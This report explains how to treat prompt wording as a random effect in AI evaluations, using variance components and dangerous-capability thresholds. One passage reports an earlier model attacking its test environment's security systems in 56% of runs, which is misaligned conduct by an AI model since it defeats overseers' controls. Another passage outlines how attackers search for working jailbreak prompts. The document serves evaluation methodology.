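# Treating prompt choice as a random effect in capability and safety evaluations of AI models

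## What an evaluation score is, and where the prompt enters

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks that testers give the model to estimate what it can do or how it tends to behave. They grade its answers and usually report a single score, such as 40% of tasks solved. That score depends partly on the prompt, which is the text that presents a task to the model. If testers reword the instructions without changing the task, the score often changes.

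Treating prompt choice as a random effect means regarding the tested wording as one draw from a population of wordings that would have served equally well, and counting the variation in scores across those wordings as part of the score's uncertainty. The approach comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational testing. Messing (2026) adapts it to large language models (LLMs) in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The stakes are highest in tests of dangerous skills, because developers use the results to decide whether a model needs tighter security before release.

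### The table behind a score

An item is one question or problem, and a trial, or attempt, is one try at solving it. These terms come from *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Testers often have a model attempt each item several times because it picks its words partly by chance and may succeed on one try and fail on the next. Some of this variation remains even when testers set the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, because the way the provider batches requests can also change the output.

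A prompt variant is one way of presenting the same item to the model, with the task, content and answer format unchanged. The full data from an evaluation then form a table with items in rows, prompt variants in columns and repeated attempts in each cell. In the small example below, which uses invented numbers, each cell gives the number of successes in five attempts.

| | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
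|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 40% | 35% | 45% |

Item 1 is easy for the model and item 4 is too hard for it, whatever the wording. But the model never solves item 2 under variant B and solves it four times out of five under variant C. A tester who had only column B would conclude that the model cannot do item 2.

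Most published scores come from a single prompt, which Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, call the dominant way to benchmark language models. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks (fixed sets of items that many testers reuse) and found none that separates out the variation due to prompts. The prompt behind a published score may not be typical, either. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. It finds some published scores in the lower tail of the spread over prompts and others in the upper tail, so using one prompt understates some models' performance and overstates others'. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) concludes that a model's correctness is better understood as a distribution over equivalent wordings than as one figure.

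Messing counts a prompt variant as a column only if it keeps the same task or grading rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. Karmakar and Chatterjee's data show why the answer format must stay the same. They ran five small models on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, and the models averaged 79.6% over four of the prompts. Under a fifth prompt, which asked for reasoning before the answer, the average fell to 14.2%, below what guessing would give. The scoring software read only the first character of each response, which now often belonged to a word such as "Let" or "First". When they searched the same responses for the final answer, the average rose to 75.5%, so a spread that included the fifth prompt's original score would have measured a fault in the scoring.

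Changes to the framing or the scaffold also fall outside the definition. A framing change alters the stated purpose, role or context, for instance by telling the model that it is helping a security team, and so may change how the model interprets the task. A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies instructions, tools and a loop of repeated calls, and replacing it can give the model new ways to solve the item. Messing, however, counts a different scaffold as a different prompt variant.

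### Mean, variance, standard error, confidence interval

The mean is the ordinary average. In the miniature table, the three columns average 40%, 35% and 45%, so the mean over prompts is 40%. Each cell here is the share of attempts that succeed. Testers sometimes count an item as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which gives a higher number and measures whether the model succeeds at least once.

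Variance measures how far values lie from their mean. The three columns differ from their mean of 40 by 0, −5 and +5 percentage points. The squares of these differences add up to 50, and dividing by 2, one less than the number of columns, gives a variance of 25. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 5 percentage points, and is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the scores.

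The same arithmetic works along the rows or among the attempts inside a cell. Two tests with equal means can differ in where their variation lies. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's summary of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), gives an example. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small data tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent within each question on the data tables than on the arguments, but their results varied more from one question to the next.

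A standard error measures how much a mean would typically vary if the testers repeated the test with a new sample. The common formula, which NIST also gives, divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. In column A, the four items have success rates of 100%, 40%, 20% and 0%, with a standard deviation of about 43 points. Dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of about 22 points, which is too large for a four-item test to be of much use. With 100 items and the same standard deviation, the standard error would be 4.3 points.

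A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the mean to two above it. With 100 items, column A's interval would be 31.5% to 48.5%. The 95% means that if testers repeatedly drew new sets of items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.

Every number in that calculation came from column A, so the interval is for the model's true average under variant A only. Suppose the testers collect 10,000 items, and variants B and C keep their averages of 35% and 45%. Column A's interval shrinks to between 39.2% and 40.8%, and it now excludes the results of both other wordings. The interval is correct and very precise for variant A, but it is far too narrow to describe the model under any reasonable wording, and the extra items have made this problem worse. Messing found in simulations that intervals that ignore the choice of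 prompt and of grader contain the true value less often as the number of items grows, because more rows do not reduce the variation between columns.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluations measure capabilities and propensities. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the task when it tried, barring unfavourable background conditions. A propensity is a behavioural tendency. In their example, a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so has the capability but not the propensity.

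OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a public account of the safety work on its Astra model, contains results of both kinds. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Another test gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and recorded whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Both were tested without the safeguards of normal use. The more capable model behaved better here, but that need not hold for other models. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports that general capability is largely decoupled from safety propensity.

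The prompt affects the two kinds of evaluation differently. In a capability evaluation, a clumsy prompt is one of the unfavourable background conditions in the definition above, so a model may fail because of the wording rather than a lack of skill. A model that refuses to answer also scores zero, whether or not it has the skill. Testers therefore try to get the model to show what it can do through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training, which is called elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that an evaluation without effective elicitation can badly underestimate a model.

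In a propensity evaluation, there may be no best prompt to look for. If users word their requests in many ways and the model misbehaves in response to a tenth of them, those responses are part of the finding. Testers may still care most about the worst case, but the worst behaviour an assessment uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out.

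### Dangerous-capability thresholds

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

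A developer can start restricting a model before it is sure that the model has crossed a capability threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the release could slip. OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra met the threshold. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

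Mistakes near a threshold cause harm in both directions. If testers wrongly place a model above the threshold, the extra safeguards can hinder useful work, as OpenAI acknowledges Astra's checks can do to legitimate defensive security work by slowing or stopping it. If testers wrongly place a model below the threshold, the developer releases it without the safeguards it needs. That decision is often irreversible when the developer publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers that anyone can download to run it.

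OpenAI's threshold is a description in words, and its staff weighed benchmark results together with expert-led attacks on a real browser and operating system. For a test score to count as evidence, somebody has to say which score would matter, and in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to publish that score. Results can fall very close to it. On VCT, a virology test, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports 23.8%, plus or minus 6.2 points, for its model and 22.0% for human experts. That range runs from clearly worse than the experts to clearly better. A reader also needs to know whether the 6.2 points account for changes in the prompt's wording, or only for different test items or another run of the same prompt.

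### A model near the line

In a hypothetical evaluation of a hazardous skill, the developer has committed to stronger safeguards if the model's success rate reaches 50%. The mean success rate over the population of prompt variants is 40%, and the standard deviation between prompts is 6.3 percentage points (a variance of 0.063², or about 0.004, with success rates as proportions). For now, we treat these numbers as exact, with no error from having too few items or attempts.

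The threshold is 10 points above the mean, or about 1.6 standard deviations. The model scores 46.3% with a prompt one standard deviation better than average, and 52.6% with a prompt two standard deviations better. So one tester with an ordinary prompt could report 40%, comfortably below the threshold, while a colleague whose prompt happened to work better reports 52%, above it. Both would have tested the same model on the same items and calculated the score correctly.

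Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on the estimand, the exact quantity that the score should estimate. More data from either tester's prompt would not settle which estimand to use, and there are three candidates. Under the mean, the model has crossed the threshold if its average success rate over prompts reaches 50%. Under the maximum, it has crossed if any prompt variant brings the success rate to 50%. Under reachable elicitation, it has crossed if a specified actor, with a stated budget of skill, time, money and access, could get it to succeed 50% of the time.

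## When prompts should count as a random sample

The hypothetical model's 40% mean and 6.3-point standard deviation describe a whole population of prompt variants, but testers see scores only for the few prompts they write. Psychologists had the same problem with experiments that used a few words to draw conclusions about words in general, and they have argued since the 1960s about when a researcher may generalize this way.

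### A result about a few words, claimed for all words

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964. The psychologist Herbert Clark used it in 1973 to illustrate what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. One experimenter believes that people do better on nouns than on verbs in some task, such as typing or spelling. Another believes the reverse. Nouns and verbs are actually equally easy on average. Each experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on those words, and finds a statistically significant difference in the direction they expected.

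Both findings can be sound. People may really type the first experimenter's nouns faster than her verbs, because she happened to pick easy nouns. Her mistake is to generalize to all nouns and verbs.

Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose that people take 500 milliseconds on average to read either a noun or a verb, and that individual words vary around this average with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. If an experimenter picks ten nouns and ten verbs at random, the average reading times of the two lists will typically differ by about 22 milliseconds by chance. Suppose also that the noun–verb difference varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. An experimenter who tests 100 people, and counts only the variation between people as error, will report a significant difference about 42% of the time, rather than the intended 5%,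 even though nouns and verbs in general don't differ. With 1,000 people the figure rises to 78%, because the experimenter is measuring the chance difference between the same two lists more precisely.

An effect is fixed if the conclusion concerns only the levels tested, and random if those levels represent a larger population. Coleman's experimenters analysed words as a fixed effect but drew a conclusion that required treating them as a random effect.

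Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, wrote that Clark's critique had a profound effect on the statistics of language and memory research. Other fields were slower to respond. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that social psychologists seldom took the sampling of stimuli into account, despite repeated warnings. In a study of implicit attitudes, for example, participants see photographs of particular Black and white people, and the researchers draw conclusions about attitudes to the two groups. Judd and colleagues attribute part of the neglect to older statistical procedures, which handled two random factors at once poorly. They recommend a mixed model with crossed random factors, which treats both participants and stimuli as samples. DeBruine and Barr (2021) describe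 the goal as generalizing to a population of "encounters" between a typical subject and a typical stimulus.

Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the criticism to tasks and research sites. He argues that psychologists routinely model differences between people as random, but few do so for the other things they clearly intend to generalize over, which can dramatically inflate the false positive rate. He says researchers should decide what to treat as random based on how far they want their conclusions to generalize. The ordinary standard error of an AI evaluation leaves out the choice of prompt, so it fails this test in the way Coleman described.

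### Two ways to ask for a count

Ball, Chen and Herley of Microsoft Research applied the argument to language models with a simple task. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, random lists of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked it how often "mango" appeared in each. One wording put the question before the list. The other began with "Here is a list:" and put the question after the list. They ran 500 trials of each wording at each of five list lengths, with a new list for every trial.

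| Words in the list | Question first | List first | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 7.6 |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 27.4 |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 28.0 |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 31.2 |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 8.4 |

Ball and colleagues used a chi-squared test to check whether these differences were due to chance. The test compares the observed counts with those expected if both wordings had the same success rate. For lists of ten words, GPT-4 was right 445 times out of 500 with the question first and 483 times with the list first. If the success rates were equal, we would expect about 464 correct answers for each. The test statistic was 20.49, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about six times in a million. The two wordings also differed significantly at the other four list lengths.

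The usual margin of error for the 89.0% score is plus or minus 2.7 points, and the other wording's score lies well outside that range. This margin accounts only for variation from the choice of list. If wording also matters, the true margin for a claim about counting is larger by an unknown amount, so Ball and colleagues regard the usual figure as a lower bound. They hold that anyone who wants to ignore wording must show that it doesn't matter, because a model may be strongly affected by changes that wouldn't affect a person.

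The experiment shows that wording matters, but two wordings are too few to measure how much scores vary. At 20 words, the two scores have a standard deviation of 19.8 points. If scores are normally distributed across wordings, the 95% confidence interval for the population's standard deviation runs from about 9 points to far beyond the 100-point scale. Ball and colleagues suggest generating many rewordings automatically and estimating the variance from those.

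Testers also cannot correct for wording by adding a constant, because the effect varies with the length of the list. With GPT-3.5, an earlier model, putting the list first raised accuracy from 17.8% to 33.0% for 20-word lists, made no significant difference for 30-word lists, and slightly lowered accuracy for 15-word lists. Current models are far more capable, so GPT-4's counting errors do not predict how they would perform, but the statistical problem does not depend on those errors.

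Ball and colleagues also replaced "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra", and accuracy on 20-word lists fell from 48.2% to 29.6%. This changes the item, not the prompt variant, because the model has a different list to count.

### The argument and its premises

For an AI evaluation, the case for treating prompts as random runs as follows:

1. The claim is about a task, which the model can or cannot do.
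2. Many prompts express that task equally well.
3. The prompts that the testers used stand for the rest.
4. The variation between the tested prompts is therefore part of the error in the score.

Most published claims about capability are about a task rather than a particular prompt. A developer who reports that a model can find software flaws means that it can do so when competently asked, whatever the wording. A company makes a narrower claim when it runs a model behind one fixed set of instructions and reports how often that product fails. The prompt is then a fixed effect, because the company has no interest in other instructions.

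The same factor can rightly be treated as fixed in one study and random in another, depending on what each study claims. Messing treats items and prompts as random but the model as fixed, because evaluators choose models deliberately and rarely want to generalize to a population of them. He also treats temperature as fixed, comparing it to a dose. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. They wanted to know whether LLMs in general make the same errors, so they treated the model as random too.

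Whether prompts should count as a random sample also depends on what the score is for. If testers want the mean over a population of prompts but have tried only some of them, variation between prompts is a source of sampling error. If a company uses exactly three prompts and tests all three, the differences between them are facts about its product and add no sampling error.

### Equivalent and exchangeable prompts

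Statisticians call a set of quantities exchangeable if their order carries no information. For prompts, before seeing any scores, the testers would make the same predictions if someone shuffled the labels. In symbols, the joint probability p(s₁, s₂, …, s_V) of the scores of V prompts is the same for every reordering of those scores. The scores may differ widely, as long as nobody has grounds to predict which prompt will do better.

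Testers can use a random effect for prompts that were not drawn at random if they judge that the prompts differ only in ways the testers cannot predict. Under that judgement the scores are exchangeable. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, if a series of exchangeable scores could continue indefinitely, testers can treat the scores as independent draws from a single unknown distribution.

New knowledge can overturn that judgement. Before the mango experiment, few people would have had a reason to expect either wording to do better. Someone who has read the results would expect the prompt with the list first to do better, at least for GPT-4. The two prompts are no longer exchangeable for that person, who should record the position of the list as a known factor. Prompts with the list in the same position may still be exchangeable with one another. Messing assumes this weaker condition, called conditional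 exchangeability.

He adds that the variants must all measure the same construct, meaning the ability or tendency being tested, which is why he sets rules about what every variant must keep the same. Shuffling labels would not reveal whether the variants fail this requirement. Ten prompts might be exchangeable and still all lead the model to misread the task in the same way. Averaging their results would then give a precise estimate of something other than the intended construct.

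### Whose prompts?

The weakest premise is that the tested prompts represent all possible prompts. Testers write their prompts or have a model write them, and there is no list of all possible prompts to sample from. At best, the results generalize to other prompts that the same process would have produced. If one careful engineer writes ten variants in an afternoon, the population is roughly the variants that engineer might have written in that time.

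Testers need to decide which population of prompts they want to draw conclusions about, then choose a way of collecting prompts that represents it. Users' prompts are often short, vague or misspelled, and a company can sample them from its logs if its privacy rules allow it. They suit claims about how a product performs or misbehaves in ordinary use, where common kinds of request should count for more than rare ones. Evaluators' prompts are clear and complete, and suit claims about what the model can do when asked competently. Attackers' prompts are the relevant ones for claims about misuse, but attackers keep whichever prompts work, so an ordinary average is a poor way to summarize results from them.

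Mixing the populations produces an average that describes none of them. Suppose that in the hypothetical evaluation the evaluators' prompts average 40% and hurried users' prompts would average 30%, each with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Pooling equal numbers of both would give a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The extra spread comes entirely from the gap between the two groups, which a tester could have reported directly.

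Some psychologists now reject the idea that the stimuli in an experiment should represent untested ones. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers have thought about stimulus selection in the wrong way for at least 60 years. He thinks they should choose stimuli for internal validity, so that the experiment tests what it claims to test, and worry less about whether other stimuli would show an effect of the same size. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, his paper with Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, observes that researchers usually pick stimuli unsystematically and without recording how, which makes confounds likely. Averaging over the stimuli then makes the confounds hard to see. The paper proposes dividing the possible stimuli into groups, sampling from each by a documented procedure, and plotting the results for every stimulus.

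Evaluators cannot ignore untested prompts so easily, because a developer who releases a model is betting on how it will respond to wordings nobody has tried. But both of the paper's practical suggestions still apply. If the rule for producing variants is written down, readers know which population the results describe. Plotting the score for each prompt can also reveal a faulty prompt that would be hidden in a variance estimate.

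### The prompt that did not ask for a letter

Messing compared three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Average accuracy under each of four prompt variants ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and differences between prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the estimated mean score. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it ran on until they were cut off. If Messing had marked these responses as wrong, the share of variance due to prompts would have risen to 70%.

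One prompt out of five thus determines whether wording seems trivial or seems to be the main source of uncertainty, because variance squares each score's distance from the mean and so gives outliers a lot of weight. For example, four invented scores of 84, 84, 85 and 85 have a variance of 0.33. Adding a fifth score of 60 raises the variance to 120, roughly 360 times as large.

The model's estimate of the prompt population would also be wrong. The five scores have a mean of 79.6% and a standard deviation of 11 points, and most mixed models assume that prompt effects follow a bell curve, so about one prompt in forty would score above 101%. Because of a single broken prompt, the model would predict that sound prompts vary enormously in both directions.

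Messing excluded the fifth variant because it failed his requirement that the answer format stay the same. Excluding it is right for a claim about knowledge, since a cut-off response does not show whether the model knew the answer. Better scoring software fixed Karmakar and Chatterjee's ARC-Challenge results, but it cannot recover an answer that was cut off, so testers have to rerun the prompt with a higher limit on response length.

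The exclusion would be wrong for a claim about how often a whole system fails. Suppose a hospital feeds a model's answers into software that accepts only a letter, and its staff sometimes forget to ask the model for one. The hospital wants to know how often the whole system fails, so its population of prompts should include those without the instruction.

Excluding prompts is risky because a tester who dislikes a low score can usually find something unusual about the prompt. Requirements such as Messing's reduce this risk, since anyone can check whether a prompt asks for a letter without looking at its score. Testers should apply such rules before running the test. If they drop a prompt afterwards, they should report its score and their reason for dropping it.

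### Paraphrases and framings

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of paraphrases and of framings in the same experiment. They told five small and mid-sized models to be two opposed characters at once, such as a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. They used eight such pairs, with 20 tasks for each. The researchers wanted to see how the models would resolve the conflict when the instructions gave neither character priority.

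They framed the double role in three ways. They told the model that it was both characters, set out two separate personas side by side, or described both sets of traits without naming either character. For the first framing, they also wrote three paraphrases that changed only the connecting words, for example replacing "both … and" with "as well as". Another model then sorted the answers by how they handled the conflict. An answer could follow one character, blend the two, present them separately or refuse.

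Lee and colleagues compared prompts using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two prompts' shares in each category. It equals the fraction of one prompt's answers that would have to change category to match the other's shares. The average distance was 0.283 between framings, 8.8 times the 0.032 between paraphrases.

If a tester put all these prompts into one random effect, the variance would mostly reflect the choice of three framings, and it would be hard to say what population those three represent. The framings were also not exchangeable, because their effects were partly predictable. As one might expect, models presented the two viewpoints separately more often when the prompt set out two personas side by side.

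The ratio of 8.8 should not be applied to capability tests. Lee and colleagues measured how models resolve conflicting instructions, a task with no right answer, and the framing changed the form of an answer much more than the side it favoured. Their paraphrases were also about as mild as paraphrases can be. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the total variation distance between two prompts is the difference between their success rates. By that measure, the two mango prompts were 0.274 apart on lists of 15 words, almost as far apart as Lee and colleagues' framings, although the only real difference was whether the question or the list came first.

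Testers cannot use the size of an effect to decide whether a prompt is a paraphrase or a framing. They have to judge whether the request still means the same thing before they see the scores. A random effect is meant to capture large differences between genuine paraphrases, and testers would hide those differences if they relabelled paraphrases with inconvenient scores as framings.

| Change to the prompt | Treatment | Reason |
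|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, sentence structure, order of question and material | Random effect | The task is the same, and testers usually cannot predict which version will score higher |
| Stated purpose, role or context | Fixed factor | The model may take the task to be a different one |
| A request to reason step by step | Fixed factor | It changes the level of reasoning, often with a predictable gain |
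| Answer format | Held constant, or a fixed factor | It can change what the scoring program is able to read |
| Scaffold | Fixed factor, unless the claim covers scaffolds in general | It can give the model new ways to solve the item |

Messing also recommends separate factors for reasoning and answer format. He counts scaffolds as prompt variants, which suits a claim about a model under whatever scaffold people use. Hardy and Kim treat families of prompting techniques as random. This is defensible for conclusions about prompting techniques in general, but misleading to a reader who wants to know the effect of rewording.

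One design can include both kinds of factor. Testers can write several paraphrases of each framing, treat framing as fixed and paraphrase as random, and judge differences between framings against the variation between paraphrases. With the hypothetical evaluation's standard deviation of 6.3 points and five paraphrases of each of two framings, the difference between the framings' averages has a standard error of about 4 points from paraphrasing alone. A gap of less than 8 points could then easily be due to the choice of paraphrases. With only one paraphrase per framing, the testers could not separate the effect of framing from the effect of paraphrase.

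### Attackers search

In safety testing, the most serious objection to treating prompts as a random sample is that attackers don't choose them at random. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack tries one wording after another and keeps the one that works. The final prompt is selected for its score, which violates exchangeability, so the average score over prompts is a poor predictor of how well that prompt will perform.

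The objection shows that the mean doesn't measure what a determined attacker can get, but the estimated spread is still useful. If scores over prompts follow a bell curve, a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 6.3 points imply that roughly 6% of ordinary prompts reach the hypothetical 50% threshold. An attacker with no special skill could find one by rewording the request a few dozen times. If the standard deviation were 2 points, ordinary rewording would almost never reach the threshold, and an attacker would need a different kind of prompt.

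The estimate applies only to the population the prompts were sampled from. A spread measured over polite paraphrases gives no information about a false story that gets the model to stop refusing, or about a method that splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. Testers have to look for those attacks directly.

Evaluators who search for the most effective prompt can still use a random effect by sampling attackers instead of prompts. If ten people with similar skills each spend a week trying to get the model to perform the hazardous task, each person's best prompt is the product of a search, but the ten people can be exchangeable. The differences between their best scores then indicate how much the result depended on who was on the team.

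## Mixed-effects models and the error they reveal

Testers who sample prompts from a population need to know how far their average score could be from the average over the whole population. They can estimate this with a mixed-effects model, a regression with both fixed and random effects that divides the variation in scores among its sources. The error from each source shrinks at a different rate as testers add items, prompts or repeated attempts, so this breakdown also helps them decide which to add.

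### Four sources of variation in a score

Suppose that testers run N items under V prompt variants, with R attempts in each cell of the table. The model for a single result is

Yᵢᵥᵣ = μ + αᵢ + φᵥ + (αφ)ᵢᵥ + εᵢᵥᵣ

Y is 1 if the AI model solves item i under variant v on attempt r, and 0 if it fails. The testers want to estimate the grand mean, μ, which is the average success rate over the population of items and prompts. μ is a fixed effect, and the other four terms are random effects, each with an average of zero. The table gives their variances in the hypothetical evaluation, where μ is 40%.

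| Term | Meaning | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| αᵢ, item | How much easier or harder this item is than average | 0.12 | 35 points |
| φᵥ, prompt | How much better or worse this prompt works across all items | 0.004 | 6.3 points |
| (αφ)ᵢᵥ, item by prompt | How much this prompt helps or hurts on this item in particular | 0.03 | 17 points |
| εᵢᵥᵣ, residual | The luck of a single attempt | 0.096 | 31 points |

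The item-by-prompt term is the least familiar. In the four-item table at the start of this report, the grand mean was 40%, item 2 also averaged 40%, and variant C averaged 45%. Without an interaction, the model would solve item 2 under variant C about 45% of the time. It succeeded in four of five attempts, or 80%. The 35-point difference comes from the interaction and luck, and testers need repeated attempts to separate the two.

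The four effects are independent in this model, so the total variance is the sum of their variances, 0.25. A pass-or-fail result with a 40% success rate has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the invented components are slightly too large, but not by enough to matter below.

Messing uses a longer version of this equation that also covers temperature, differences between models and interactions among the factors. When testers evaluate only one model, the prompt component combines how well a wording works for models in general with how well it suits that model. A threshold decision about one model depends on the sum of the two, so the testers do not need to separate them.

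### The error of an average

The average of all N × V × R results is an estimate of μ. Its variance is

σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(item×prompt)/(N×V) + σ²(residual)/(N×V×R)

and its standard error is the square root of this sum. Each divisor is the number of separate draws of that effect in the data. Every item that the testers run under one prompt shares the same draw of the prompt effect, so extra items and repeats leave the second term unchanged. Only more prompts reduce it.

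A component that looks negligible can therefore still account for most of the error. In the hypothetical evaluation, prompts account for 1.6% of the variance of a single result (0.004 out of 0.25). If the testers average 2,000 items under one prompt, prompts account for 97% of the variance of that average. To interpret a small percentage for prompts, a reader needs to know whether it refers to single results or to an average, and how many items the average includes.

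### A pilot, then a projection

Generalizability theory uses this formula in two steps. In the generalizability study, or G-study, testers run a small pilot that pairs every item with every prompt, and they estimate the variance components from the results. In the decision study, or D-study, they put those estimates into the formula with other values of N, V and R to compare the precision of many designs before running any of them.

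Estimating the prompt component involves a subtraction. Suppose that the pilot has 30 items, five prompts and three attempts per cell, or 450 calls. The five prompts' average scores will differ because some prompts are better than others, but also because 30 items do not fully average out the interactions and luck. With the components above, the expected variance of the five averages is

0.004 + 0.03/30 + 0.096/90 = 0.0061

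which is about half as large again as the true prompt variance. Testers estimate the last two terms from the variation inside the table and subtract them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes the same problem with estimates of models' abilities, which spread out more than the true abilities do. In practice, software estimates all the components together. Messing uses restricted maximum likelihood, which looks for the variances that best explain the data after allowing for the fixed effects.

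The pilot needs repeated attempts because, with only one attempt per cell, testers cannot separate the interaction from random variation between attempts. They can still project the error of other designs with one attempt per cell, since both variance terms are divided by the same number in those designs. However, they cannot tell whether repeats would help.

Testers should also check that each repeat is a new response. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied benchmarks on which one LLM grades the answers of others, and asked each judge to grade every answer three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeated cells contained byte-for-byte identical responses because the service relaying the calls had stored the first response and was resending it. This would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

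To find out roughly which component is largest, Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, two prompts and three repeats, which takes about 180 calls. In his simulations, the projections reliably identified the most useful change to a design. When he broke the model's assumptions in several ways, such as by making some prompts much more variable than others, the projected errors were off by no more than 9%.

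### Five ways to spend 2,000 calls

Suppose that the testers in the hypothetical evaluation can afford 2,000 calls. If they run one prompt on 2,000 items, the variance of their average is

0.12/2,000 + 0.004/1 + 0.03/2,000 + 0.096/2,000 = 0.0041

and the standard error is 6.4 points. The usual formula, which uses only the spread between item scores, gives 1.1 points. It misses the prompt effect because all 2,000 results share it, so it adds nothing to the spread between them. The usual 95% interval would extend 2.2 points on either side of a score that is typically about 6 points from the true mean. Only about a quarter of such intervals would contain the true mean.

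| Design | True standard error | Usual formula | Nominal 95% intervals that contain the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 2,000 items | 6.4 points | 1.1 points | 27% |
| One prompt, 200 items, ten attempts each | 6.9 points | 2.8 points | 58% |
| Ten prompts, all on the same 200 items | 3.3 points | 2.6 points | 88% |
| Fifty prompts, each on its own 40 items | 1.4 points | 1.1 points | 88% |
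| A fresh random prompt for each of 2,000 items | 1.1 points | 1.1 points | 95% |

The choice of design could change what the developer concludes about the 50% threshold. If the score is 40%, a correct interval for the one-prompt design runs from 27% to 53%, so the developer cannot rule out that the mean over prompts has reached the threshold. With ten prompts on 200 items, the interval runs from 34% to 46%, so the developer can rule it out, even though this design uses only a tenth as many items.

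Repeating one prompt ten times on each item is the worst use of the budget because it reduces only the residual term, which was already tiny.

When every prompt is run on every item, testers with a fixed budget can add prompts only by using fewer items. With one attempt per prompt-item pair, the best number of prompts is roughly the square root of (calls × prompt variance ÷ item variance). Here that is √(2,000 × 0.004/0.12), or about eight prompts on 250 items, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Ten prompts on 200 items is therefore close to the best fully crossed design. The last two designs in the table do better because they never use the same item twice.

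### A fresh prompt for every item

The last design works because giving each item its own prompt removes a correlation between items. When two items share a randomly chosen prompt, an unusually good prompt raises the chance of success on both. In the hypothetical evaluation this correlation is only 0.016 (0.004 divided by 0.25), but 2,000 items form almost two million pairs, and together these small correlations produce nearly all of the 6.4-point error. With separate prompts, wordings that help on some items offset wordings that hurt on others. The usual formula is then also correct, because the spread between items includes the prompt effects.

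Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on standard benchmarks in *Instance-level Randomization*. For each item, they randomly chose the worked examples in the prompt, the task description, the format and the labels on the answer options. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the correlation between items fell from 0.457 to 0.119. On Winogrande, where a model works out what a word refers to, it fell from 0.177 to 0.091.

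Li and colleagues needed about three runs, instead of about 6.5, to get the standard deviation of the average score down to 2 points. Some of that difference arises because the three runs varied several factors at once, while the 6.5 runs varied one at a time. The factors also included worked examples as well as wording, and worked examples can teach a model something about the task.

The method needs many prompts. If the testers spread only ten prompts across the 2,000 items, the average score still depends on which ten they wrote, and the standard error is 2.3 points instead of 1.1.

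A more serious drawback is that the testers cannot separate the variance due to prompts from the rest. They run each item once, with one prompt, so they can estimate only the total variance of 0.25. They would have a precise estimate of the mean but would not know whether prompts typically differ by six points or hardly at all. They therefore could not estimate how much better a good prompt would do, which matters if the threshold concerns the maximum score or the score an actor could reach.

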